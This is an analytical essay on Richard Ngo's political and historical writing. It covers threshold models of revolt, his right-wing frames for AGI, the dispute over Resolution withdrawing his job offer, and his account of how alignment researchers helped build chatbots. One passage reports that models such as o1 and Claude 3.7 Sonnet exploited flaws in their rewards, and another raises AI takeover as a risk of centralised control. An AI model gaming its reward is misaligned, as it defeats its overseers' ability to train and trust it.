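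Kuran also claimed in 1995 that a new kind of falsification had replaced the old one, in which white Americans privately opposed racial preferences but feared sounding racist. *Power Lies Trembling* extends this account to the sudden rise of Donald Trump's movement. Claims like this are hard to check because people may be quiet out of fear or because they are content, so anyone who treats silence as hidden dissent will find it even where people are content.

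### One threshold out of a hundred

Ngo thinks the most valuable part of Kuran's book is its use of threshold models, in which each person acts once enough other people are acting. He explains them with graphs borrowed from the blogger Eric Neyman, but a 1978 example by the sociologist Mark Granovetter is easier to follow.

Suppose 100 people are standing in a square, and each will join a riot once a certain number of others have joined. Their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts rioting alone. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins, which brings in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

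If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still start, but nobody would be willing to join a single rioter, so the riot would end with one person.

The average threshold has only gone from 49.50 to 49.51, a change no opinion poll could detect, yet one crowd burns down the square and the other watches a lone troublemaker. Sudden political change is so hard to predict because the result depends on small gaps in the distribution of thresholds, and outsiders can't see the thresholds, especially if people are hiding their views. Many people probably don't know their own threshold until they face the choice.

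We can write the same process as a formula. If F(n) is the number of people whose threshold is n or lower, and nₜ people are acting now, then at the next step

nₜ₊₁ = F(nₜ)

The group stops changing when F(n) = n. In the first crowd, this happens only when n = 100. Changing one person's threshold creates another stopping point at n = 1.

In a larger population, F is roughly a smooth curve. In Ngo's example, if 35% of people wear face masks, and seeing this would make about 50% willing to wear one, mask-wearing will spread. It settles at a point where each new mask-wearer brings in fewer than one other person. A balance point where each newcomer brings in more than one is unstable, so a small push in either direction will grow. Ngo thinks the curve for coups is very steep in the middle, so support soon either collapses or becomes almost universal. A good argument might make everyone willing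 to act with five percentage points less support. From most starting points this changes nothing, but near a tipping point it could change the outcome.

*Power Lies Trembling* acknowledges several limits of these models. They allow only two choices, although most people stay neutral on most issues, and adding a neutral option can make the group cycle. They have no memory, so they can't represent momentum. They also assume that everyone responds to the whole crowd. In the first crowd, if the person with threshold 1 is at the back and can't see the first rioter, the riot fails even though nobody's threshold has changed. Ngo doesn't present a measured curve for any real movement, so the models show that cascades can happen but not how often.

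One reader thought AI policy was stuck in this way. He cited estimates of between 2% and 12% for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity, which he thought would justify treating AI safety as seriously as the military. Nobody does this, he argued, because everyone takes everyone else's inaction as a sign of good reasons to ignore the risk. Another reader pointed out that private investors had put $130 billion into AI in 2024 and could easily fund much more safety work. Perhaps they don't believe in the risk, or can't see anything useful to pay for. You can't tell which explanation is right from the inaction alone.

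### Acting before others do

Ngo concludes that people should say what they believe more often, even on controversial topics, because more people may agree with them than it seems. The second crowd shows why this might work. If one more person is willing to riot whatever the others do, there are two rioters. Anyone with a threshold of 2 then joins, and soon everyone has. But if the next-lowest threshold were 20, nobody else would join and the extra rioter would be arrested. The model therefore supports speaking up, though people can't use it to tell in advance whether doing so will help.

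Causal decision theory judges a choice only by its effects, and one extra protester has almost no effect on a large crowd. Ngo thinks this is misleading because people's decisions are strongly correlated. He prefers evidential or functional decision theory, which both account for the fact that people who reason like you will probably make the same choice. If you decide to march, it's more likely that others will too. On this view, you should look for a decision that works well if many people make it at once.

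That takes what Kierkegaard calls a leap of faith, and Ngo compares three ways of facing it. A pragmatist commits to a cause when the expected benefits are high enough. This works up to a point, but other people don't rely on him because they can tell he'd leave if the expected benefits fell. The knight of resignation accepts that he will probably lose and fights anyway. He is reliable, but because he won't think about success, he is bad at planning for it or inspiring others. The knight of faith acknowledges the worst outcome and still believes that things will turn out well. Ngo's examples include George Washington stepping down after two terms, Churchill holding out against Nazi Germany, and Alexei Navalny returning to Russia.

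Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024, with Vladimir Putin still in power. We remember Washington and Churchill partly because they succeeded, and many more people had as much faith and lost. The knight of faith also fits poorly with the argument about correlation, which works best for ordinary people, whose choices resemble each other. A knight of faith is very unusual, so his decision is weak evidence of what anyone else will do. He has to influence people in the ordinary way, by letting them see him act.

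Ngo admits he has no simple recipe for telling faith from delusion, but he suggests looking at motives. If you act out of love for values that many people share, they will recognise part of themselves in you and can coordinate around it, whereas fear creates a "neurotic and self-destructive movement". He describes people who cooperate like this as a distributed agent, with copies of the same motives in different heads. This is coalitional agency applied to a crowd. But looking at motives can miss delusion, because plenty of fanatics sincerely love their cause and share it with thousands of others.

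Six months later, Ngo added a postscript saying he was uneasy about having focused so much on popular revolt. He wrote that marching against an oppressive government can be admirable, but that it is mob-like and doesn't ensure the next government will be better, as many Iranian revolutionaries found out. He had become more interested in faith directed at building a just, well-governed coalition, though he wasn't yet sure what he meant by that. The postscript fills a gap, because threshold models can help explain whether a crowd wins but not whether it deserves to.

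In a comment on someone else's post about protest movements, Ngo also doubted that findings about authoritarian regimes would carry over to campaigns against AGI companies, because people who protest against a dictator have to worry about violence and coercion. Speaking out is much easier without those threats.

### Why the third wave is different

In his talk, Ngo divides the history of effective altruism and AI safety into three waves. From about 2005 to 2013, people were mostly working out what mattered, and needed to think about consequences and question what others took for granted. In the second wave they mobilised, founding OpenAI, DeepMind's safety team and large funding organisations in the hope that a few huge successes would make up for many failures. This required practical skill and firm rules against lying and fraud. The third wave began when their actions started to have national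 and global effects. Ngo's examples include the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, the launch of ChatGPT, and the government summits and institutes on AI safety.

Ngo thinks the old approach to risk no longer works at this scale. If you fund ten start-ups, and nine fail while one is worth 100, you have done very well. But if you make ten attempts to shape AI policy, and one does 100 units of good while the other nine each do 20 units of harm, you have made the world worse by 80 units. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why he wants people to worry more about whether their impact is positive and less about how big it is.

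Ngo's main cautionary example is environmentalism. He claimed that the movement had "caused climate change" by blocking nuclear power, and that it had also obstructed clean energy projects, new housing, geoengineering and golden rice, a crop modified to provide vitamin A. Commenters thought this was far too strong. One pointed out that fossil fuel companies were already causing climate change. Another said that nuclear plants are expensive and slow to pay for themselves, so they might not have replaced fossil fuels even without opposition. A third, a public critic of mainstream environmentalism, noted that Ngo had left out the movement's large successes against air and water pollution and had misnamed the law he was criticising. Ngo admitted that he had got the name wrong and that writing "caused" without a qualifier was sloppy, but he still thought people were too willing to treat a pattern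 of failures as a series of accidents.

He then asked what the equivalent for AI safety would look like. The movement might greatly accelerate AI, or damage relations between the US and China. Blocking open models could slow research into how they work. Centralising control over AI could make it easier for an AI to take over, and badly designed rules could stop companies from using safety techniques.

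Ngo presented these as things that could happen, so the talk isn't evidence that they already had. But in a later comment he wrote that he had long suspected that AI safety had "messed up big-time" by leading to the founding of the AGI companies, but had carried on as before until he saw the drama at OpenAI first-hand. He called the fight over its board the biggest single thing that made him start thinking about politics.

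Ngo planned to pay people roughly $2,000 to $5,000 to write up what the community should learn from its past mistakes. David Mathers, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, worried that Ngo would just be paying people to agree with him. Ngo called this a fair complaint and said it was roughly why he hadn't offered the money yet.

Ngo wants researchers to study politics partly to avoid disaster. He also expects the study of societies and technical alignment research to inform each other, because he takes a scale-free view of agents.

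### Talent, bureaucracy and some bad graphs

In his own political analysis, Ngo tries to explain the American culture wars through two forces. Technology increases the returns to talent, since one engineer at Google can change a product that a billion people use. Bureaucracy also keeps growing, because organisations make sure no particular person can be blamed, and nobody is in a position to stop it. In his account, the left resents the wealth of a few successful people, the right resents the influence of a few cultural elites, and neither can do much about it.

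He admitted that two factors couldn't possibly explain so much and asked people to correct him, which they did.

The most important correction concerned growth. Ngo said that US growth had been twice as high as European growth over the past 20 years, and that regulation was basically the reason. A commenter called AGB read the figures off Ngo's own graph as 55% for the US and 35% for the EU between 2000 and 2022. Over the same period the US population grew by about 20% and the EU's by about 5%. Dividing each economy by its population gives

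US: 1.55 / 1.20 ≈ 1.29

EU: 1.35 / 1.05 ≈ 1.29

So output per person grew by about 29% in both places, and population growth explains almost the whole difference.

AGB also claimed that American and western European workers had long been about equally productive. Erich Grunewald replied with several reports in which Europe had fallen behind since 1995. In one of them, 72% of the gap in output per person came from productivity and 28% from hours worked. AGB looked again and found that sources mostly agree that the EU's productivity is now about 82% of the American level. But for the 1990s, one source gives 74% and another 95%, so it is unclear whether Europe has been catching up or falling behind.

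Even so, the current figures are awkward for Ngo. The estimates AGB found put Germany 1% to 8% below the US, and the other western and northern countries are similarly close. These are the countries Americans usually mean when they complain about European regulation. The EU average is low because of southern and eastern Europe. Regulation may explain part of that, but showing it would require a separate argument.

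Other graphs had problems too. Ngo showed that each extra IQ point brought roughly twice as much extra income in a younger American cohort as in an older one. The writer Gwern Branwen answered that people who spend longer in education start earning later, which can make the graph's slope steeper without changing their lifetime earnings. A reader on LessWrong asked why Ngo's figure for US government spending, about half of the economy, didn't match another graph. Ngo thought one graph might include state spending and the other only federal, but doubted this explained the whole difference.

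He never answered AGB directly. He acknowledged in general terms that people had challenged his graphs, and said he was a "big-ideas thinker" who lost motivation when he felt pressure to be careful. He added that readers should discount his views somewhat for this reason. That's honest, but the growth figure was his evidence that regulation had held Europe back, so a listener who remembered the idea and forgot the warning would have learned something false.

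### Anarchy or concentration of power?

Ngo connects his two forces to two fears about AI. People who worry that technology gives individuals too much power see AI as a source of anarchy, because a few terrorists could use it to make biological weapons, so they want central control. People who worry about bureaucracy are more afraid that a few officials, companies or AIs will control everything, so they want to spread AI widely. Ngo associated the first fear with Democrats and the East Coast, and the second with Republicans and Silicon Valley. He expected nearly everyone to start worrying about AI safety as AI improved, and feared that the two camps would end up almost at war.

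Mathers thought this map of American politics was wrong. Many people on the left want to break up large technology companies because those companies have too much power, and many distrust the security services as well. Ngo agreed about corporate power. But he said that people inside government find it hard to oppose its growth, and the insiders he knew in AI governance were the most worried about anarchy.

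Commenters also disagreed about what counts as spreading power. One said that AI image generators had decentralised it, since anyone could now make pictures in the style of the Japanese animation studio Studio Ghibli. Another replied that much of the power had moved from artists to OpenAI, which could withdraw the tool at any time. Both can be true, since many people can gain an ability that one company still controls.

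In the talk, Ngo used Elon Musk as the main example of someone who wants to prevent concentrated power, and said Musk wanted his company xAI to produce a "maximally truth-seeking AI" that would decentralise control over information. A LessWrong commenter accused Ngo of believing an obvious lie. The commenter argued that Musk would benefit from centralisation, and news outlets had reported that xAI's chatbot Grok had temporarily blocked results linking Musk and Trump to misinformation. xAI blamed a new employee. Ngo replied that the articles didn't show that Musk had ordered the blocking.

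Oliver Habryka agreed that the incident was ambiguous, but offered an even bet that within a year Musk would clearly enact and endorse censorship of criticism of himself or the Trump administration. Ngo said he basically agreed, and realised he had misstated his view by not separating people's political platforms from what they really want. In his revised version, someone like Musk favours decentralisation until he can centralise power himself, and then tries to do that. Ngo thought this was probably slightly too cynical, since parts of Musk sincerely believe in decentralisation, but he guessed that the parts that want power would win.

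The mistake is surprising, because Ngo's own essay on structural power-seeking explains why people look past a group's stated motives. The revision also changes the problem he had set his audience, which was how to satisfy two groups with reasonable fears. If one group's leaders will drop its principles once they are winning, a compromise has to work even when those leaders break their word.

To bridge the divide, Ngo points to the US Constitution, which tries to prevent both anarchy and tyranny through checks and balances. He thinks rules for AI need something equally robust, and that an agency with the power to approve or veto new systems wouldn't be enough. He also wants people to design governance *with* AI, for example by having a neutral AI give an independent opinion in a political dispute, though he said he didn't yet know what this would look like. One difficulty is deciding who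 would build the neutral AI, and one commenter warned that a government could rig it to justify whatever it wanted.

### Virtues instead of plans

Ngo doubts that a movement can pick a target and pursue it as fast as possible, because the world reacts to large political projects. Rules aren't enough either. A company can do shady things while staying within the law, but politics has few clear lines, so a dishonest politician can do enormous damage without crossing one. He therefore thinks the third wave needs virtue ethics, which focuses on being the kind of person who does the right thing for the right reasons, because others can trust such a person in situations that nobody planned for.

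Ngo particularly wants to keep sensitive decisions away from people who are driven by guilt or feel personally responsible for saving the world. He compares the AI safety community to first responders, who are very important but would make a mess if they tried to do the whole job themselves.

Raymond Arnold, who posts on LessWrong as Raemon, agreed with much of the talk but thought "be virtuous" was too vague to tell anyone what to do. He argued that it matters a lot which virtues you have, and that environmentalists lacked some important ones rather than virtue ethics in general. This seems right, and it's a serious problem for Ngo's advice, since the activists who opposed nuclear power presumably thought they were being brave and responsible. Ngo names truth-seeking and integrity, and *Power Lies Trembling* adds courage. These virtues might have made environmentalists more honest about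 nuclear power, but they don't tell you whether to support a particular AI law.

Another commenter drew the opposite lesson from the same example. He thought environmentalists would have done better if they had paid more attention to consequences, because they would have accepted solutions like nuclear power that offended their taste for nature. He also rejected the idea that AI safety is on the same team as the rest of humanity. He thought the movement should prepare for a fight over open models, which it might have to win if they made biological weapons much easier to build. His disagreement with Ngo depends mostly on how dangerous such models will be and how much time people will have to react, which no one can determine from a theory of virtue.

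## How did Ngo's politics enter the debate over his work?

Ngo's politics became a subject of dispute in the summer of 2026. Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, offered him a job and then withdrew the offer. By his account, its founders feared that his public political views would put off other researchers. Since 2025 he had been arguing that right-wing ideas can help people prepare for AGI.

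### Three ideas from the right

In *Applying right wing frames to AGI geo politics* (2025), Ngo argued that people badly underrate three right-wing positions, given where AI is heading.

He took the first from the philosopher Nathan Cofnas, who claims that left-wing egalitarianism dominates intellectual life because discussing cognitive differences between groups is taboo. The most contentious part of that subject is race and IQ. In *Intelligence: Knowns and Unknowns* (1996), a task force of the American Psychological Association found no direct support for a genetic explanation of the gap in average IQ scores between Black and white Americans, and concluded that nobody knew the cause.

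Ngo agreed with Cofnas about the taboo, but thought today's differences would look tiny beside those separating ordinary people from AIs, or from people with brain implants or engineered genes. He wanted societies that can work well when abilities are extremely unequal, and suggested calling this outlook "asymmetrist", though he admitted he couldn't yet summarise what followed from it. One commenter replied that the left has always accepted that tools and capital make some people more powerful, and that the real disagreement is over how to distribute the benefits. The commenter also thought the reference to Cofnas was unnecessary, which seems right because a huge gap between humans and AIs would cause the same political problems whatever explains test scores today.

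The second position is protectionism. If a small country opens its borders to the companies and currency of a much larger one, it gets richer at first but may lose control of its own affairs. Ngo noted that trade often came before colonial expansion. He expects the whole human economy to end up in the small country's position, with AI-run companies as the foreign power. He therefore wants to stop people from basing AIs in places with weak rules while using them to gain influence in Western countries. He doesn't mind that protectionism slows growth, since he expects society to be struggling with the pace of change already.

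One problem is that protected economies could fall behind those that let AIs run everything. Ngo answered that the US and China together could probably deter everyone else from deploying power-seeking AIs if they trusted each other. International control of AI would then depend on a bargain between the two countries. One commenter pointed to Qing China, which restricted trade and was later dominated by much smaller countries.

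This could happen quickly. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the US and China start with a combined economy 20 times as large as that of the countries with weak rules. If the two grow by 3% a year and the others by 30%, the lead disappears in about 13 years. Ngo's plan could still work, but only if the two superpowers used their advantage early.

The third position is national conservatism, which holds that a government should mainly look after its own citizens. Ngo thinks AGI makes this more important, because a fully automated country could flourish economically and politically without benefiting any of the people in it. He argued that leaders who try to serve all humans end up in conflict with their own citizens. He credited China's government with getting this right, despite its many flaws. He didn't want the West to copy China's censorship, but he wanted some non-coercive way for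 a nation to give more weight to people with a stake in its future. He warned that without one, the most persuasive voices will belong to AIs.

An Australian commenter feared that the US would serve its own citizens if it alone had AGI, with apocalyptic consequences for everyone else. Another commenter suggested that a government could try to benefit all humans while giving its own people priority. Ngo's argument counts against treating everyone equally, but it doesn't rule out this compromise.

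The deepest disagreement was over liberalism. One commenter thought that people should have to justify each restriction on freedom they propose, and that the new right doesn't even try. Another replied that liberalism lets people with very different values live together because they gain from trade, but that those gains may disappear once AIs can do all the work. If human labour keeps its value, the case for abandoning liberal rules is much weaker.

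Readers also asked why Ngo needed to call the ideas right-wing. He said the label pointed people to intuitions that connect all three, but agreed that he could explain this in the text instead.

### The curriculum

In October 2025, Ngo released the *21st Century Civilization curriculum*, a reading course he put together with the political analyst Samo Burja. In his introduction, he wrote that Western countries can no longer build infrastructure quickly, keep crime low in their cities or run competent bureaucracies, and that modern elites often seem unserious by historical standards. The course has 11 weekly sections, including one on technology and a final one on virtue. Most of the readings are blog posts and essays, partly because Ngo wanted clear and honest writing on topics that many people consider taboo.

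One reader argued that Ngo had picked the wrong problems, because most people are much more afraid of losing their job, home or healthcare, and these threats come from exploitation by elites. Ngo replied that healthy markets would make such threats less frightening, and that overregulation had made markets unhealthy. He added that much elite exploitation doesn't benefit elites, since American healthcare wastes huge sums that nobody receives. The reader answered that people also feared losing their jobs and homes in India in the 1980s and England in the early 1800s, where American-style regulation couldn't be the reason.

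Ngo hoped the course would at least show people who strongly disagreed with him that the worldview was coherent, though he didn't expect it to convert them.

### The offer from Resolution

Resolution was first called Sequent. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported its launch in June as a nonprofit founded by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Timaeus, a group that works on alignment theory. Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that it changed its name two weeks later because a start-up founded by a friend was already using the old one. Resolution planned to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

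Ngo says he had informal talks with three of Resolution's founders, Jesse Hoogland, Daniel Murfet and Geoffrey Irving. They offered him a job as a staff research scientist in agent foundations, with no team to manage, and he signed the offer a few days later. He then told Hoogland about the curriculum and suggested running it again before he started, so that nobody would mistake it for Resolution's work.

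Hoogland pointed out some controversial parts of the course and arranged a meeting with Ngo and Murfet. The course's topics included racial differences in IQ, the feminization of academia and anti-white racism, alongside a good deal of material that wasn't right-wing. Ngo thought they might ask him not to run the course, but instead they told him they wanted to withdraw the offer.

Ngo learned in a later conversation that his tweets concerned Irving more. Irving hoped to recruit academics who were new to alignment and worried that they might not join if they heard about the tweets. Ngo didn't get the impression that any particular person had complained. By Ngo's account, Irving also said he would have made the same decision about equivalent left-wing tweets.

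The founders' reasons are known only from Ngo's description of private conversations, as there is no known account from Resolution. He credits them with making the offer although they already had some sense that he was controversial, and says many other organisations would have rejected him earlier. He also admits that he should have mentioned the curriculum before accepting.

### Why he thinks researchers need politics

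Ngo thinks the decision was ethically wrong and will make it harder for Resolution to solve alignment. His ethical objection is that it could discourage free inquiry. He has enough money to keep saying what he thinks, but younger and poorer researchers may learn from his case to avoid dangerous subjects.

Ngo's scientific argument is that theories of agency need evidence from politics, because he believes the same principles apply to minds and societies. He wrote to the founders that if researchers want to know how more capable agents might disempower less capable ones, colonialism is probably their best example. He also wanted them to understand why academia had failed to deal with the risks of AGI, a failure he linked to how universities have changed over the past century.

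He added that taboos do practical harm. He thinks they explain why the populist upheavals of the past decade surprised almost all intellectuals. He also thinks AI safety would be in a better position if its advocates had been more committed to truth-seeking ten years ago, because they would have been less likely to side with the Democrats and alienate Trump's movement. One commenter disagreed, pointing to AI safety bills with support from both parties, and expected the issue to become partisan eventually whatever the community did.

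Ngo's argument about colonialism is a good reason to study conquest and trade, but a weaker reason to hire someone with his politics, since historians of many political views study the same events. The argument about taboos is harder to assess. Intellectuals may have missed the rise of populism because they were afraid to discuss certain subjects, but they may also have trusted bad polls or known too few populist voters.

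Ngo worries more broadly that fear of offending people tends to grow. Commenting later on a dispute within the PauseAI movement, he argued that an organisation that cares a lot about not alienating people can easily persuade itself to go too far to accommodate them. On this view, an organisation that drops a researcher to reassure hypothetical recruits might also give in when a government or an AI company applies real pressure.

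### Would he have driven people away?

One commenter argued that Resolution's founders could turn Ngo down without betraying any principle, even if he has excellent ideas and treats everyone well. In the commenter's hypothetical, some of his political attitudes are both wrong and harmful, and other good researchers have sound reasons to be wary of such attitudes and don't know him well enough to make an exception. Hiring him could then do more harm than good. The commenter doubted that all of these conditions held, but thought outsiders couldn't rule out that they did without talking to the people Resolution hoped to hire.

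An early employee also affects what outsiders think of an organisation. Resolution had a lot of recruiting to do, and $52 million of its grant depends on a combination of hiring success and computing needs, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Ngo doesn't mention money among the founders' reasons, but losing recruits could clearly have cost Resolution some of that $52 million.

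One of Ngo's defenders replied that a place for world-class intellectual work needs people who will think uncomfortable thoughts, and that a culture with no room for people like Ngo excludes about half of America. Critics answered that few people in Resolution's hiring pool are on the right. One critic argued that the rationalist community had already absorbed ideas like Ngo's, so academics from outside that community would add more intellectual diversity than he would.

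Another defender suspected that the founders wanted to keep out a political opponent and used the feelings of future recruits as an excuse. If so, it is strange that they offered him the job. The defender answered that they hadn't read the curriculum when they made the offer, which fits the order of events but doesn't show their motive.

Much of the dispute therefore depends on how many strong candidates would have refused to work with Ngo, and nobody has published that number. If many would have refused, even some people who value free inquiry would have found it hard to hire him, but if only one or two would have, Resolution gave up a researcher it wanted for little benefit.

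### The posts he declined to condemn

The one thread Irving cited was about different views of nationhood. One reader found it tame and couldn't see why anyone would object. Another then looked through Ngo's recent reposts, found several about race and immigration, and thought they were much more provocative.

Zach Stein-Perlman, a commenter who thought Resolution was right to be worried, cited Ngo reposting an account called Department of Deportations. Ngo asked what was distasteful about the account, apart from its general enthusiasm for deporting people. Others then quoted posts they considered cruel and openly hostile to Black people.

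Ngo conceded that the posts were "not very tasteful" and said he wouldn't repost them. He said he believed he had shared only one post from the account, and that sharing it didn't mean he endorsed the rest. But he declined to call the posts reprehensible, and said much of the content seemed exaggerated but contained "a kernel of important truth". He explained that he thought people selectively used liberal norms to push society towards an illiberal left, and that he didn't want to take part. He also thought the old norms had proved unstable and needed replacing.

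His critics thought this was backwards. They argued that mocking people for their race erodes the liberal norms that protect everyone, and that someone can support strict immigration laws and still object to such mockery. This is a strong point against Ngo, because condemning a cruel post doesn't commit anyone to condemning only the right.

A more sympathetic commenter thought that tolerating malicious posts conflicted with Ngo's own advice to choose robust strategies, which still work if your theory of the world is wrong. Tolerating such posts might do some good if they help people admit what they privately believe. If that theory is false, the posts are just cruel and careless with the truth, and they make polarisation worse.

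Ngo replied that he was merely declining to make a statement, not counting on the posts to help, and that he thinks inaction is often more robust than action. He acknowledged one weakness in this defence, since he had sometimes attacked the left while saying too little about Trump's bad behaviour, including corruption, and said he intended to fix this.

The commenter objected that explaining at length why you refuse to say something is very different from staying silent. Ngo largely agreed. He said his first question had been defensive and a mistake, and that he should have looked at the account before asking it. He still thought he had to reply eventually, because people on LessWrong reasonably take silence to mean that someone has no answer.

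### The research without him

Resolution later announced an agent foundations team that didn't include Ngo. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen listed the members as himself, Sam Eisenstat, Kaarel Hänni, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant. Ngo had drawn on work by Demski and Garrabrant for his theory. The team's first projects include trust, legitimacy and better foundations for game theory, all of which matter to coalitions that have to keep their promises.

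Gillen had also shared one of Ngo's concerns about Resolution, that its work on automating alignment research might make AI more capable in general. His best guess was that Resolution would avoid this, and he said that by joining, the team was not endorsing everything else Resolution did.

The dispute over Ngo's politics doesn't settle whether coalitional agency is true. The theorems he published with Lee and Kondor can be judged by their proofs, and his proposals about auctions and voting by whether those procedures work. His political judgement is more relevant when he uses a political claim as evidence, such as his argument that dictatorships tend to fall behind other countries, but anyone can check that claim against history. The dispute matters more for who will want to work with him and how far people trust his judgement when they can't check the facts themselves.

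## Does Ngo show that alignment researchers sped up AI?

Ngo shows that alignment researchers did much of the work that turned language models into chatbots. He doesn't show how much later the AI boom would have started without them, and he doubts that anyone can work this out reliably. His accusation in *What just happened?* is about trust as much as speed. He argues that the alignment community planned to advance alignment faster than capabilities but did roughly the opposite, and that some of its members gained a lot of power in the process. Published papers support much of his history, but his explanation for it relies heavily on guesses about other people's motives.

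### The plan and the slippery slope

The plan allowed alignment researchers to speed up AI somewhat. AGI is much more dangerous if it arrives before people know how to align it, so what matters is how much alignment work researchers have finished by then. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that alignment needs 20 years of work and AGI is 15 years away. A project that adds two years of alignment progress and brings AGI one year closer is worthwhile, because researchers will have finished 16 years of work instead of 15. If it brings AGI three years closer, they will have finished only 14, and the project will have done harm.

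Ngo doesn't think MIRI paid much attention to this calculation. In 2015, MIRI's Nate Soares said it guided its research by asking what people would still be unable to solve if the problem were far simpler. Ngo thinks the plan became important later, when more people in the field started justifying research by its consequences, as effective altruists do. That made it easy for people to fool themselves, because almost anyone can imagine a future in which their favourite project helps.

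In the first post of the series, Ngo describes a related mistake he calls "jumping down the slippery slope". Someone decides that an outcome is inevitable, concludes that contributing to it makes no difference, and becomes one of the main people causing it. His central example is an email in which Sam Altman proposed what became OpenAI to Elon Musk. Altman wrote that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. One commenter thought Ngo's reading was too kind to Altman, who may simply have seen an opportunity to gain power.

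Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 may have been more than a fifth of all the charitable money OpenAI received. It looked like only 3% at the time because OpenAI had launched with $1 billion in pledges, but Ngo cites a TechCrunch report that donors gave only $133 million in the end. This shows that a funder can badly underestimate its share, though not that OpenAI would have failed without the grant. Ngo puts more weight on the credibility that OpenAI gained when well-known alignment researchers joined it.

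### Why machine learning researchers weren't persuaded

Ngo thinks science advances when people invent concepts that link together into a new picture of a subject, which he calls an ontology. Early rationalists had such a picture of AGI. It included the idea that an AI could have goals different from the objective its developers trained it on. Most machine learning researchers ignored or mocked this picture. Andrew Ng, one of the best known, compared worrying about AGI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Even at DeepMind, Ngo recalls, most of the researchers he met in 2018 treated the company's official goal of building AGI as an eccentricity.

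Ngo partly blames academic habits. Researchers had to defend each idea separately in a paper, with an experiment or a proof, so they studied whatever was easiest to prove things about. Until recently, for example, almost all theoretical work on reinforcement learning dealt with problems small enough to list every situation in a table. He also blames the rationalists, who treated informal arguments about AI risk as far more decisive than they were and put a lot of effort into winning over sceptics that could have gone into improving their concepts. In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, Ngo (2026) considers the push to engage with machine learning on its own terms a significant mistake, and includes his past self among those who pushed for it.

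The failure to persuade academics also affected funding. In 2017, Open Philanthropy's Daniel Dewey cited AI researchers' lack of support for agent foundations as a reason not to give MIRI much money. Ngo objects that this let people who didn't yet take AGI seriously decide which research on AGI was worthwhile.

*Did the alignment community underestimate its power* offers a different explanation, that new ontologies rarely replace old ones until experiments count against the old ones. Physicists had the Michelson–Morley experiment, which failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether. The alignment community had only theory until companies trained language models with much more reinforcement learning, and models like o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet began to exploit flaws in their rewards. If this is right, clearer thinking would probably not have persuaded many academics in 2015. It also creates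 a problem for Ngo, because he criticises alignment researchers for building the capable models that produced the evidence their theory needed.

### Pragmatic alignment and pessimization

Ngo uses "pragmatic alignment" to describe a group of people who justify their work by its expected effects on AGI and accept such justifications from others, but almost never challenge anyone who misuses them. This failure to challenge misuse matters most to him. A bad argument does limited damage if colleagues point it out, but he thinks people in this community were too charitable, and too afraid of powerful people, to do so.

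He argues that the result was pessimization, his term for producing the opposite of your stated goal. He told a reader that you can pessimize something by pushing it in the wrong direction, without reaching the worst possible outcome, just as you can optimize something without making it perfect.

A commenter replied that this depends on what you compare it with. Alignment methods would probably be worse today, at the same level of capabilities, if nobody had ever worked on AI safety, but they might be better if the same people had all refused to do capabilities work. By the second standard, the commenter argued, you could also accuse effective altruists of pessimizing animal welfare, because some of them worked on AI when they could have been helping chickens. Another commenter thought the second comparison was still fair, since refusing to work on capabilities was an obvious option that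 fitted the original plan.

Christiano is central to Ngo's history because he supplied many of the arguments for the new approach. He thought people might build "prosaic" AGI, which requires no fundamentally new ideas about intelligence, and that alignment researchers should prepare for this. He also expected AI to improve gradually. Ngo thinks events have supported both ideas. But when Christiano joined OpenAI, people took his good predictions as a reason to trust the company's strategy, and Ngo could find no public criticism of OpenAI from Christiano's time there.

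### OpenAI

Around 2018, alignment researchers made three similar proposals for scalable oversight, which means supervising AIs on tasks that people can't easily check. Christiano wanted to combine many AIs that imitate humans into a more capable system. Irving proposed having AIs debate each other, and Leike proposed recursive reward modelling.

RLHF was supposed to be the first step. Researchers used it to teach agents simple behaviours in toy environments, then applied it to language models in a series of papers that led to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Ngo says a far-sighted person who cared only about capabilities would have done almost the same work. He points out that Christiano had based his safety arguments largely on imitation, but that the papers added reinforcement learning because it performed better.

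Anyone can check this against the papers, but the papers can't show why people wrote them. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, gave a scientific defense of starting with RLHF. He argued that if researchers skip the simple method and go straight to debate, they can't tell whether the debate helped or whether any human feedback would have worked as well.

Dario Amodei, who ran OpenAI's safety team and later co-founded Anthropic, pushed to scale up from GPT-1 to GPT-2 and then GPT-3. In 2019, he told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted a model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. Irving told the journalist Sebastian Mallaby that the team had struggled to get models to obey instructions and then decided to "just make the language models stronger". Both statements appear in published books, Hao's *Empire of AI* and Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*,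 and are good evidence that researchers used safety to justify scaling. But the researchers didn't all agree with scaling. Mallaby lists Christiano among those who favoured scaling aggressively, while Christiano told Ngo that he hadn't supported scaling up GPT-2.

Ngo's account of WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, relies much more on memory. John Schulman was working on it when Ngo joined OpenAI, and Ngo remembers him presenting it as an alignment project, on roughly the grounds that a model that can look things up will be more honest. This attracted several researchers who cared about alignment. An unnamed member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", because WebGPT already had the question-and-answer format and the RLHF training. Ngo also understands that ChatGPT reused much of WebGPT's code. But he doesn't remember how the ChatGPT team justified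 the launch, and only guesses that they expected someone else to do it if they didn't.

### DeepMind

During Ngo's time at DeepMind, its leaders mostly expected AGI to come from agents that learn in virtual worlds. Legg had recently founded a safety team and a secretive AGI team, and some of Ngo's friends called the latter the "danger team". The AGI team spent a while building a huge game world called Gaia, where agents were meant to become intelligent by repeating parts of evolution, such as hunting and eating each other. Ngo doesn't think anything came of it. DeepMind paid relatively little attention to GPT-1 and GPT-2.

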